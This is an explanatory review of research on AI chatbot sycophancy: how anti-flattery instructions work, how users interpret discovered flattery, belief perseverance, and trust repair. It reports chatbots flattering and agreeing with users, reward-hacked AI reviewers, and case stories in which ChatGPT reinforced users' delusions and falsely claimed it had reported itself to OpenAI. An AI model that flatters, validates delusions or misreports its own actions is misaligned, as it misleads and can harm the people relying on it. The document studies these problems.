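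Telling an AI to be strict may also do little more than lower its scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), AI reviewers of research papers gave 95% of the papers a lower score when told to be strict, and the average score fell from 6.3 to 4.9. But the papers stayed in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two rankings. An author who asked for a strict review would have got a lower score without learning much more about how their paper compared with others. These figures do not show which set of scores was closer to the papers' true quality.

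Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested instructions similar to those users write for themselves. A short one was to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing with it. A longer one was to put truth before approval and treat the user's claims as hypotheses. They tried both on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives scores out of 100 for how positive the models' critiques were and how far the models went along with users in open-ended conversations.

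| Measure | No instruction | Short instruction | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive critiques, Llama | 49 | 25 | 35 |
| Positive critiques, Qwen | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| Agreement, Llama | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Agreement, Qwen | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The instructions made the critiques less positive but barely changed the agreement. A user of either model could easily have concluded from the less positive critiques that the flattery was gone. In conversation, though, the chatbot would have kept validating them and accepting their framing of a problem about as often as before.

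On factual questions, the instructions had mixed effects. The short one reduced how often Llama gave in to a user's unsupported wrong answer from 57% to 22%, but Qwen's rate fell only from 51% to 48%. When the user added an argument, even an empty one, the instructions helped Llama much less, and Qwen remained about as easy to sway as without them. The instructions also made some ordinary answers less accurate. On a general-knowledge quiz in which no user expressed an opinion, the short instruction reduced Llama's accuracy from 62% to 37% and Qwen's from 40% to 22%. On a harder multiple-choice test, accuracy hardly changed. Larger models may well follow such instructions with less loss of accuracy.

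Shapira and colleagues found a different drawback in four larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, and it was correct half the time. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they made the models less willing to accept claims from both the user and the trustworthy source. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87). Telling a chatbot to stop deferring to the user may also make it less willing to accept a sound correction.

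The form of the answer also seems to matter. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), instructing models not to be sycophantic left much of the sycophancy in place and increased it in some models, but the same instruction also limited them to a single word, "yes" or "no". According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model cannot finish reasoning, suppressing its sycophancy also suppresses its correction of its own mistakes. When the model has enough room to reason, the two effects become separable, and self-correction is the larger one. A user may so do better to question an answer and let the chatbot reply at length than to demand a blunt verdict.

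More reasoning does not always help, however. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning led an older model, LLaMA 2, to accept 75% of users' correct suggestions but did little to stop it from accepting wrong ones. Special training made the model much more resistant to wrong suggestions, and it still accepted 72% of the correct ones. This training is available to developers but not to ordinary ChatGPT users.

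Some popular advice might backfire. Reddit users in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* recommended describing one's reasoning to the chatbot instead of just giving it instructions. But in Shapira and colleagues' tests, the small models accepted a wrong answer more often when the user gave a reason for it than when the user merely insisted on it (90% versus 85% for Llama, and 72% versus 38% for Qwen). Hiding one's opinion looks more promising, because the larger models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than from the user.

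### When selective discounting can work

Feedback on outcomes has the best support among the things that seem to help people discount selectively. Institutional investors see what happens to the shares, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments a model's record of errors made a detectable difference only to people who learned the right answers. Chatbot users get such feedback when they run code. They may never get it on a poem or a moral question, and it can come too late on a business plan. So they could learn fairly quickly that the code is sound and still not know how far to discount the praise.

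When outcomes are slow or absent, users can instead rely on an outside comparison that does not depend on their opinion. The random examples in the rule-discovery experiment were useful because the chatbot chose them without regard to anyone's guess. Asking a second chatbot is less useful, especially if the question reveals which answer the user hopes for, because other chatbots overpraise people too. An editor who does not know the author is a better check.

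Users also need to know which outputs the flattery affects. It can affect the chatbot's verdict on a user's plan, the examples that support it and the objections that the chatbot leaves out. Users may discount only the compliments because those are easy to spot. It would be better to distinguish answers that could depend on what the user thinks or hopes from answers that the chatbot would have given anyone. If a user asks when Napoleon died without offering a guess, the chatbot would have given anyone the same answer. But if the user suggests a month and the chatbot confirms it, the reply could depend on the user's guess, even if it contains no praise.

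## Whether users see flattery as an error or as deceit

The three views make different assumptions about what users think they have discovered. Users who see flattery as an error, like a kitchen scale that reads heavy, should learn to discount the praise and keep trusting the AI's other answers. Users who see it as deceit should start to doubt those answers too. Users who take it for ordinary politeness may change very little, and the praise may go on influencing them.

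Only the Reddit posts come from people who had discovered an AI's flattery for themselves. The other evidence concerns an accountant accused of misconduct, human flatterers, chatbots whose behaviour the researchers explained only after the experiment, and written examples of other people's conversations.

### A mistake and a dishonest act

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared reactions to the same offence when it was attributed to incompetence and when it was attributed to dishonesty. Business students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed interview with an applicant. Partway through, the recruiter told her that people at her last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version the accusation was that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other that she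 had done it on purpose.

In a pilot study, students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. In the first main experiment, 200 other students also saw her response. She either denied the accusation or admitted it, apologised and promised not to do it again. Which response worked better depended on what she was accused of. The table gives average ratings out of seven, and its last column covers only participants who saw her admit the offence.

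| Accusation and rating | Before | Just after accusation | After admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 |
| Mistake: integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 |
| Mistake: likelihood of hiring | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 |
| Deliberate: competence | 5.57 | 3.68 | 5.74 |
| Deliberate: integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Deliberate: likelihood of hiring | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 |

At first, each accusation also damaged trust in the quality it didn't concern. The accusation of ignorance lowered her integrity rating by 1.81 points, and the accusation of dishonesty lowered her competence rating by 1.89. Kim and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the film in the pilot study stopped before she could respond, which left students wondering what else might come out. When she admitted the offence, the accusation damaged trust only in the quality it concerned. Participants thought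 the dishonest accountant was about as competent as the pilot group had thought she was before the accusation, but they were less inclined to hire her than the accountant who had made a mistake.

The reluctance to hire her was less clear in a second experiment, in which 444 people also read the state accountancy board's ruling on the case. Among those who saw her admit the offence and then read that she was guilty, the likelihood of hiring her was 4.21 after a mistake and 4.07 after a deliberate act. The ruling mentioned "malfeasance" in both cases, which may have made the mistake look worse.

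A user who reacted to flattery in the same way might think the chatbot dishonest but would still believe that it knows chemistry. They would be less sure that it was telling them what it knew. That doubt matters little for code, which they can run, but a good deal for a medical answer they can't check.

Kim and colleagues use Reeder and Brewer's 1979 theory to explain why one dishonest act counts for so much. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but that an unskilled person cannot perform well, so they treat a single failure as weak evidence of incompetence. By contrast, they assume that a dishonest person often behaves well, for instance when someone is watching, but that an honest person never cheats, so they treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty.

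Likelihood ratios show the difference. Suppose good accountants botch 5% of difficult returns and poor ones botch 20%. A poor accountant is then four times as likely as a good one to botch such a return, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If honest accountants falsify one return in 10,000 and dishonest ones falsify one in 100, the ratio for a falsified return is 100.

An inflated compliment is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than an accountant's falsified tax return, because honest people also praise dinners they didn't enjoy. It is also unclear whether people assume that an honest chatbot would never flatter, the way they assume that an honest accountant would never cheat.

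### What each explanation implies

Kim and colleagues told participants why the tax return was wrong, but chatbot users usually have to work out for themselves why the praise was inflated. The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study explained the flattery in several ways, each of which gives a different reason for distrust.

Some users saw the flattery as a by-product of training on human raters' approval. If this is right, users should be wary of any answer that this approval could have shaped, including agreement and tactful omissions as well as compliments. The same applies to any chatbot trained in a similar way. This explanation gives users little reason to doubt an answer that raters would not have wanted to change, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

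Others saw the flattery as the company's choice. One compared it to the features that social networks use to keep people engaged. Another cited instructions, reportedly from GPT-4o's system prompt, to match the user's "vibe". If so, users should distrust whatever benefits the company, including the offers of further help that end many answers and the company's own assurances that it has fixed the problem. This distrust has limits, because a company that wants to keep its subscribers gains nothing by giving them code that doesn't run.

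A third group thought that the chatbot was reflecting users' own wishes back at them. One poster warned that if you say you felt ill after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, ChatGPT will lean towards confirming the worry. The poster suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead, to get a more balanced answer. This explanation gives users reason to distrust their own prompts, and they would be partly right to do so. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 overpraised more often when users asked what it thought. But it sometimes overpraised without being asked, so careful wording is only a partial solution.

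Finally, some posters saw the flattery as kindness. One compared ChatGPT's manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Users who see the praise this way don't feel that their trust was breached. They can still be misled if they treat acceptance as an appraisal, because a therapist can accept a client without endorsing the client's plans.

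| Explanation | What to distrust | What the user can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of training | Praise, agreement and omissions, in similar chatbots too | Answers that approval had no reason to change |
| Company's choice | Whatever serves the company, including its assurances | Answers the user can check, or where accuracy also pays |
| Mirror of the user | Replies to prompts that reveal a hoped-for answer | Replies to neutral questions |
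| Kindness | Nothing, provided the user does not take praise as appraisal | Comfort as comfort, and other answers as before |

In the draft-review example, the flatterer's praise is almost no evidence that the draft is good, whether the cause is greed, kindness or a badly chosen reward signal. Users who find the flattery sweet should therefore discount the praise as much as those who find it sinister, though the two groups can reasonably differ about what else to doubt.

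Several explanations can also be true at once. In OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, the company's choice of reward, the training and users' own ratings all played a part in one process, so no single one of them was responsible.

A user who decides the flattery was an error still has to work out what kind of error. The chatbot may be unable to tell a good essay from a bad one, in which case its criticism is worthless too. Or it may be able to find the faults but leave them out because its training rewarded warmth. In that case, asking it for the three weakest paragraphs might produce useful criticism.

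### Whether deceit requires intent

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to try to make them believe something false. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light misleads its owner without deceiving them, and if a chatbot has no intentions, the same is true of its flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take roughly this position in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They attribute no intent to the model and trace the manipulative qualities of its answers to its design and training. They also separate intentional manipulation, such as tuning a model to maximise screen time, from accidental manipulation. Yet they call both "dark patterns", a term designers usually reserve for deliberate tricks, because they define dark patterns by their effect on the user.

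A company can deceive people through a device that has no intentions, as a grocer does by setting a scale to read heavy. A grocer who discovers that a scale reads heavy, says nothing and keeps the extra money is also cheating, or close to it, while one who never knew is at worst careless. Whether an AI company deceived its users likewise depends largely on what it knew and what it told them. OpenAI soon withdrew its April 2025 update, and its account of the update suggests carelessness. The instruction to match the user's "vibe" is evidence that a company chose a friendly tone on purpose, but not that anyone wanted the model to praise bad work.

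People can also flatter without meaning to. Vonk, in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, defines ingratiation by its motive, so helping a friend study counts only if the aim is to be liked, perhaps in order to borrow their car. But she adds that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, and may think they simply got along well with the other person. They aren't lying, but their compliments still depend more on what they want than on what they have seen. A model trained on approval is in a similar position, except that it need not want anything.

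Intent matters for predicting what happens after the flattery is discovered. A faulty scale keeps the same fault after its owner finds out, so the same correction keeps working, whereas a person who cheats looks for another method. This is the best reason for responding to deceit with general distrust, but it applies less to chatbots than to people, because a model does not normally plan around a user's suspicions. Training could still have a similar effect. If users begin to give lower ratings to obvious compliments but still reward agreement, the next model may compliment less and agree just as much, without anyone at the company having intended it.

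### When flattery looks like a tactic

The experiment by Sun and Wang, which varied a chatbot's compliments and its agreement separately, gives some reason to expect agreement without compliments to escape suspicion. Participants discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes on average, then rated how artificial or insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a score for authenticity out of seven:

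| Manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The reversal between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the standard errors, neither row's difference would be significant alone. Participants also rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81), which makes it less certain that the compliments caused the reversal. Participants may have been reacting to informality or some other difference in style.

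In Sun and Wang's statistical model, the complimentary, agreeable chatbot lost trust only indirectly, by seeming less authentic. But its agreement also made participants less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and its compliments gave them a stronger sense of human contact. Both reactions were associated with more trust in the chatbot's competence. Users may therefore find a chatbot somewhat fake and still trust it because talking to it is pleasant.

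Participants explained their chatbot's agreement in different ways. Of those whose chatbot both complimented them and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A man whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him saw neither error nor deceit. He doubted that it was programmed to agree and thought he had been making good points. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several come together.

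### Recognising manipulation and accepting it

People who suspect a motive do not always object. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, nearly all in their twenties, about 11 kinds of manipulative behaviour. For each kind, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one, without knowing beforehand that one was meant to be manipulative. They recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases but still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of those 310 (18%).

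For flattery, the figure was 8 out of 25 people, or 32%. Elsewhere Shi and colleagues count only 17 people who recognised the flattery. The interviewers explained the behaviour to anyone who saw nothing manipulative, so the 25 may include people who recognised it only after the explanation.

The flattering reply gave a user a generous estimate of their IQ. One woman did not entirely believe the figure but liked having it. She said she would not have noticed the manipulation if nobody had pointed it out, and that it would have subtly influenced her, but she saw no need to avoid such replies. Another participant said this kind of flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

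Participants reacted differently when the reply could do serious harm. In one example, a chatbot congratulated someone for stopping their medication. A participant who had found this heart-warming felt deceived when she compared it with a reply that urged the person to see a doctor. The chatbot's intentions were no clearer in this example than in the one about IQ, so people may infer deceit partly from how much harm the answer could have done. If so, two users who discover the same flattery could explain it differently because one had asked about a limerick and the other about leaving a job.

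Participants also blamed different parties in different cases. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In the flattery case, 6 blamed the user, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Someone who blames themselves may decide to be more careful without thinking any less of the chatbot.

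These interviews are fairly close to discovering flattery in real use, since some participants liked a reply and then learned what was wrong with it. But they had liked it for only a few minutes, and it was about someone else. It is easier to accept an inflated IQ score in an interview than to accept that one's own novel got the same praise as everyone else's.

### How recipients and onlookers judge a flatterer

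People may judge a flatterer differently when they are the one being flattered. According to Vonk, who addressed this in the 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, onlookers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets are less suspicious and generally like the flatterer. Onlookers are especially quick to notice when a junior flatters a senior, because the junior plainly has something to gain. The target enjoys the compliment and has little wish to examine it. In an interview for Radboud University's *How the ego inhibits personal development and social attachment*, Vonk said people find it irritating to watch someone curry favour with the boss, although the tactic works.

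Users can keep some of this goodwill even when they recognize a compliment as flattery. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, an experiment with praise from computer-generated faces, participants rated one face's compliments as more flattering than a sincere face's. They liked the flattering face less than the sincere one but more than a control face, and they rated its feedback as more reliable than the control's.

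Users' stake in the praise they received could protect a chatbot's reputation after they discover the flattery. A user who has enjoyed months of praise has a reason to prefer the gentlest explanation, such as kindness or a technical slip. They also have a reason to defend the chatbot's judgement, because without it the chatbot's good opinion of them would mean nothing. An onlooker has no such stake and loses nothing by calling the chatbot a sycophant.

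But Vonk's recipients had not discovered that they were being flattered. A compliment is pleasant partly because it suggests that someone has noticed something good about you, and a user who learns that the chatbot praises everyone can no longer believe that. The user may also feel foolish, while an onlooker would not. The Reddit user who gave up a project after learning that the people-pleasing was deliberate wrote that they had been foolish to trust the chatbot. Discovery could therefore make recipients harsher than onlookers, reversing the usual pattern.

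Researchers could test which happens by having one group write short stories and get a chatbot's praise for them, while each person in a second group reads one of those stories along with the praise. Both groups would then watch the chatbot give nearly the same compliments to a deliberately terrible story. Before and after this, the researchers would measure how honest and competent people thought the chatbot was, and how much they relied on its answers to unrelated factual questions. If Vonk's pattern persists after people discover the flattery, the writers should still think better of the chatbot than the readers do. The researchers would have to compare the final ratings as well as the drops in ratings, because the writers would probably start with more trust in the chatbot.

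The same experiment could test whether the explanation for the flattery matters. Some participants would read that the model had learned to flatter from users' ratings, others that the company used those ratings because it wanted people to come back, and the rest would get no explanation. Both explanations can be true of the same model, so researchers wouldn't need to lie to participants. If people treat a commercial motive as deceit and respond with blanket distrust, participants told about that motive should also rely less on the chatbot's factual answers. If they respond as Kim and colleagues' participants did to the accountant who admitted acting on purpose, they should rate the chatbot as less honest but about as capable as before.

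## What happens to the self-confidence that the praise built

Someone who discovers that a chatbot has been flattering them has to revise their opinion of both the chatbot and their own work. The opinion of their work may be harder to change. By then they may have found their own reasons to think the work is good, told friends about it and spent money on it, and none of that disappears when they stop trusting the chatbot.

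The direct evidence comes from a few people who told journalists how they stopped believing ChatGPT, and their cases are extreme. The most useful experiments are much older and involve no AI. Psychologists gave students false test scores and later admitted the scores were false. This resembles discovering flattery more closely than a warning does, because the students had already believed the scores.

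### How much confidence a chatbot adds

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on how sycophantic chatbots affect people's certainty and self-image. In the first, which PsyPost describes, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their views, some with one instructed to challenge them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

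Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with the control group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme in their attitudes and 4.04 points more certain of them. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so an ordinary conversation about politics may entrench people less than these figures suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann even found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to an AI that favoured each person's own side.

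The sycophantic chatbots also inflated participants' belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the assigned topics were political issues. A user who later learns about the flattery might reconsider what the chatbot told them about gun control without thinking to revise their opinion of their own intelligence.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's position, and others only agreed or disagreed. Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than challenging ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. The difference therefore came mainly from the one-sided facts. Users who discover the flattery would probably also find these facts harder to dismiss than a compliment, because the facts may well be true. Rathje and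 colleagues did not test this, as they measured attitudes right after the conversation, when participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

### False scores that outlasted the truth

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers presented the task as a measure of social sensitivity. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, a third of the participants heard that they got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. The researchers had assigned these scores at random before anyone read a note.

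Researchers told the students that their scores were worthless as evidence of their ability, and the students understood and accepted this. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than students who had received low ones. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, meaning that a belief survives even though the person knows the evidence for it was worthless.

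Low scores also had a lasting effect, and in the second experiment, observers who watched a student do the task and overheard the explanation kept their impression of her ability too. Vanity therefore can't fully account for the results. Ross and colleagues suggested that people look for causes as soon as they hear a result. A student who scores 24 out of 25 might remember that friends confide in her and decide that she is perceptive about people. After the researchers withdraw the score, her friends still confide in her. If she had scored 10, she might instead have remembered, just as accurately, a time she misjudged a classmate.

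Some of the undergraduates received a fuller explanation, called a process debriefing, in which the researchers also discussed belief perseverance. Ross and colleagues report that this was generally enough to remove the mistaken self-assessments. Besides discrediting the score, as the ordinary explanation had, it gave students a reason to distrust the conclusions they had drawn from it. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) summarise the earlier literature and note that most early studies likewise found that standard debriefing did not completely undo the effects of several sorts of deception.

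In 2007, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler questioned how much the original debriefing had discredited. The students learned that their scores were false, but they could still believe that the test was a valid measure of a real skill. A student who had found the notes easy to tell apart could reasonably assume that her real score would have been high. Some of the students' apparent stubbornness may therefore have been a sensible response to an incomplete explanation. According to Greenspan and Loftus, the revised debriefing by McFarland and colleagues explained what goes on "behind the scenes" when researchers give false feedback.

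The same gap can appear when a user discovers that an AI flattered them. A user who reads that ChatGPT's praise was "overly supportive" has learned that the praise was too high. They may still assume that the chatbot was exaggerating real merit, so that "brilliant" must mean at least "good". The Reddit user who gave ChatGPT bad business ideas and got approval for all of them learned that, for this kind of work, approval hardly depended on quality. If McFarland and colleagues' objection is right, this second kind of discovery should lower a user's opinion of their own work more than the first.

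Perseverance could be stronger or weaker with a chatbot than it was in the laboratory. The students had held their beliefs only briefly and had no stake in them, and the people who had invented the scores told them outright that the scores were made up. A chatbot user may have had months to collect reasons for believing the praise, and seldom gets such a definite retraction. On the other hand, hardly anyone has a settled opinion of their skill at judging suicide notes, so the students had little reason to doubt a false score. Most people who show a chatbot their poems already have some idea how good the poems are, and other readers may have told them.

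### The reasons that remain

People can remain overconfident even after they discount the praise. In an imaginary case, a founder wants to sell booking software to dentists and at first gives the plan a 20% chance of succeeding, or odds of 1 to 4. ChatGPT praises the plan for months and finds her an encouraging market report, and a trial customer renews their contract. She gives the praise a likelihood ratio of 4, as if it came from an honest reviewer, and gives the report and the renewal a ratio of 3 each. If the three are independent, her odds become 36 to 4, or a 90% chance of success, and she hires two people.

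Then she discovers that ChatGPT praises nearly every plan, so its praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Her estimate now depends on which of the other reasons she keeps:

| Evidence she counts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None (her first estimate) | 20% |
| Praise, report and renewal | 90% |
| Report and renewal | 69% |
| Renewal only | 43% |

If she discounts only the praise, her confidence drops to 69%. This will feel like a serious correction, and she can defend the figure without quoting any of the compliments. But ChatGPT also chose the market report. If it would have found an encouraging report for almost any plan, the report is no better as evidence than the praise was, and her confidence should be 43%. To get there, she has to ask how she came by each of her reasons, and whether she would have found a similar one if the plan had been bad.

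She hired the new employees because of the praise, so hiring them is no evidence that the plan was good. It does give her a motive to keep believing in the plan, since she may have to dismiss them if she stops. But they may also have made the business more likely to succeed than it was in the spring, as a capable engineer can, so simply going back to her first estimate would not be right either.

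The founder and the numbers in this example are invented. Ross and colleagues' experiments support the idea that people's opinions of themselves can outlast the feedback that produced them, and Rathje and colleagues' support the idea that one-sided facts from a chatbot change people's attitudes. The example also relies on three inferences: that reasons gathered over months survive a discovery as students' quick explanations did, that people keep a chatbot's reasons as readily as their own, and that having staff to pay makes the reasons harder to give up.

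### Doubting the chatbot and still believing it

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, told NPR his story in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and it soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. Brooks had doubts almost from the start and objected that he had not graduated from high school. ChatGPT replied that this was probably why it was great that someone like him, with a "unique perspective", had made the discovery. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient.

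Futurism reports that Brooks asked the chatbot for its honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy, it replied "Not even remotely crazy". If a chatbot gives this answer whether or not it is true, asking again provides no new evidence. But a user who treated each of 50 such replies as slight evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would multiply the odds that the answer is true by about 117.

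Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT's claims after he checked them outside the conversation. He had warned government authorities in Canada and the United States about the supposed cybersecurity threat, and when nobody responded, he began to have doubts. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible. After that, he confronted ChatGPT and got it to admit that none of it was real. By then the episode had lasted about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Brooks was asking Gemini about a claim of fact; a second chatbot would be a poor way to judge a novel if it also tends to overpraise.

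The admission was no more reliable than what came before it. Brooks was now angry and wanted someone to act, and ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had reported itself to OpenAI for human review. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole conversation and found that this was false.

ChatGPT's confession that it had manipulated Eugene Torres seems to have started a new delusion. It had persuaded him that he was living in a simulation. He finally grew suspicious when it assured him that he could bend reality and fly (Psychiatric Times, 2025). When he confronted it, it answered, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It claimed to have done the same to 12 other people and to be undergoing a "moral reformation". According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, Torres then came to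 believe that he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's morality. He had changed his mind about what the chatbot had been doing to him, but he still believed he had an important role.

Micky Small, a screenwriter in California, also kept believing ChatGPT after a first disappointment. It had told her she would meet her soulmate on a beach on 27 April 2025 (Bond, 2026, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*). Nobody came, and the chatbot apologised for misleading her. Moments later it returned to its earlier persona and told her she had been brave to go. She kept hoping for nearly four more weeks, until a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookstore, also failed to happen. This time she reread her conversations to find out how it had happened. She still uses chatbots and finds them helpful, but when she feels one drawing her in, she forces it back into what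 she calls "assistant mode".

Another man, whom NPR calls James, had spent $900 on a computer to free what he took to be a sentient ChatGPT. He was still convinced of his mission when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised his own experience. Nothing in his own conversations had shown him that he was mistaken, but learning that ChatGPT had done much the same with a stranger made it hard to go on thinking that he had been specially chosen. James and Brooks now help run a support group called the Human Line. Another of its moderators told NPR that some people who have recently come out of such an episode still speak of their own chatbot with reverence.

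Most people who discover that an AI flattered them will not have experienced anything as extreme as these cases. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, may be showing signs of mania or psychosis. Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone causes psychosis. They suspect that the reported breakdowns involved people already close to serious mental illness, although Brooks and Torres reportedly had no history of it. Journalists also hear mostly from people who eventually recognised what had happened, or from their families.

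The pattern of doubt followed by reassurance may still be common in milder cases, since a user who wonders whether a chatbot is flattering them can easily ask the chatbot. Ordinary users may also wait longer for a clear answer. Small could see that there was nobody at the bookstore at 3:14 p.m., but the author of a mediocre novel can attribute each rejection to taste.

### Deciding that the work was worthless

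Users can also lower their opinion of themselves too far. Brooks felt ashamed after the episode and, as Nolan reports, worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. The Reddit user who learned that ChatGPT's encouragement was routine gave up the project.

Uninformative praise isn't evidence that the work is bad, so discounting it in the draft-review example returns the estimate to 30%, not zero. The founder whose confidence drops from 90% to 20% is ignoring a customer's renewal as well as the compliments. If her confidence drops to 5%, she is treating the flattery as a sign of failure, which would make sense only if ChatGPT praised bad plans more often than good ones.

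Users can have good reasons, apart from discovering the flattery, to become less confident than they were before the praise. A novelist whose chatbot admired every chapter has missed months of criticism and may have kept scenes that a frank reader would have cut. The finished book could then be worse than she could reasonably have expected when she began. It could also be better, because the praise kept her writing every day and gave her a lot of practice.

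A harsh verdict may last as long as a flattering one. Ross and colleagues' students held on to low scores as well as high ones, presumably because they had found explanations for both. A user who decides in the first hour after the discovery that their work was always hopeless can quickly find evidence for that belief, such as an old rejection letter or a friend who never finished reading the manuscript. They might then go on believing it despite later encouragement from people who mean it. The same would apply to a user who reacts by telling the chatbot to be brutal and then believes the result. This is again an inference from students given invented scores.

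Users may also judge themselves too harshly for being taken in. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT could not report its own conversations to the company. He still found its claims so convincing that he contacted OpenAI to check. If someone with his knowledge could waver, then believing a chatbot's claims is weak evidence that a person lacks intelligence or sanity. Brooks told NPR that the key to getting past the shame was talking to others who had been through the same thing.

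A user can lose motivation even when their judgement is sound. In Benoît and colleagues' essay experiment, feedback encouraged writers to back themselves, and their beliefs about their grade did not fully explain the effect. After discovering the flattery, a novelist could therefore judge her book correctly and still stop writing because she no longer has the encouragement. She might lose more by stopping than by misjudging the book, even though she would not have overcorrected.

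Correcting the facts may not quickly relieve the disappointment. In a doctoral dissertation on debriefing, Miketta had people play a virtual ball-tossing game in which simulated players left some of them out. The excluded participants felt worse, and a revised debriefing of the kind that supposedly works best did not make them feel better. Some of the effects lasted several hours after the session. Being left out of a game differs from losing a chatbot's good opinion, so the comparison is loose. But if the disappointment lasts as long, a user would do well to wait a day before deciding whether to discard a manuscript the chatbot had praised.

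## Whether trust recovers after an apology or a fix

Users who discover the flattery often keep using the chatbot. The chatbot may apologise when challenged, or the company may announce a corrected model. Trust may then recover without good reason, because the chatbot can apologise without changing its behaviour and a fix can be partial. Trust may also fail to recover when it should.

Researchers have not yet tracked whether users regain trust in a flattering AI after an apology or a fix. The experimental evidence comes from studies of a money game between people, robots that made mistakes, and chatbots that got a fact wrong.

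### Broken promises in a money game

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the effect of bad behaviour from the effect of lying about it. In each round of their game, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, believed they had the same human partner throughout, but the researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five, and participants saw these choices even when they had kept their money.

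In four of the eight groups, the partner sent participants a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology ("I really screwed up"), both or neither. The researchers measured trust by how many participants passed their money, and fitted a curve to estimate where passing would level off if the honest rounds continued. The long-run percentages below are based on the researchers' projected earnings. The ratings, out of seven, are participants' final judgements of how trustworthy the partner was.

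| Message before round 3 | Long-run passing, no lies | Long-run passing, after lies | Final rating, no lies | Final rating, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Both | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

Honest behaviour was enough to restore trust when the partner had only been greedy, but not when the partner had also lied. With no further message from the partner, the two groups were equally wary in round 3, just after their losses, but a gap of 15 percentage points opened in round 4 and grew to 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. The lies seem to have done lasting damage by making each later act of honesty less reassuring.

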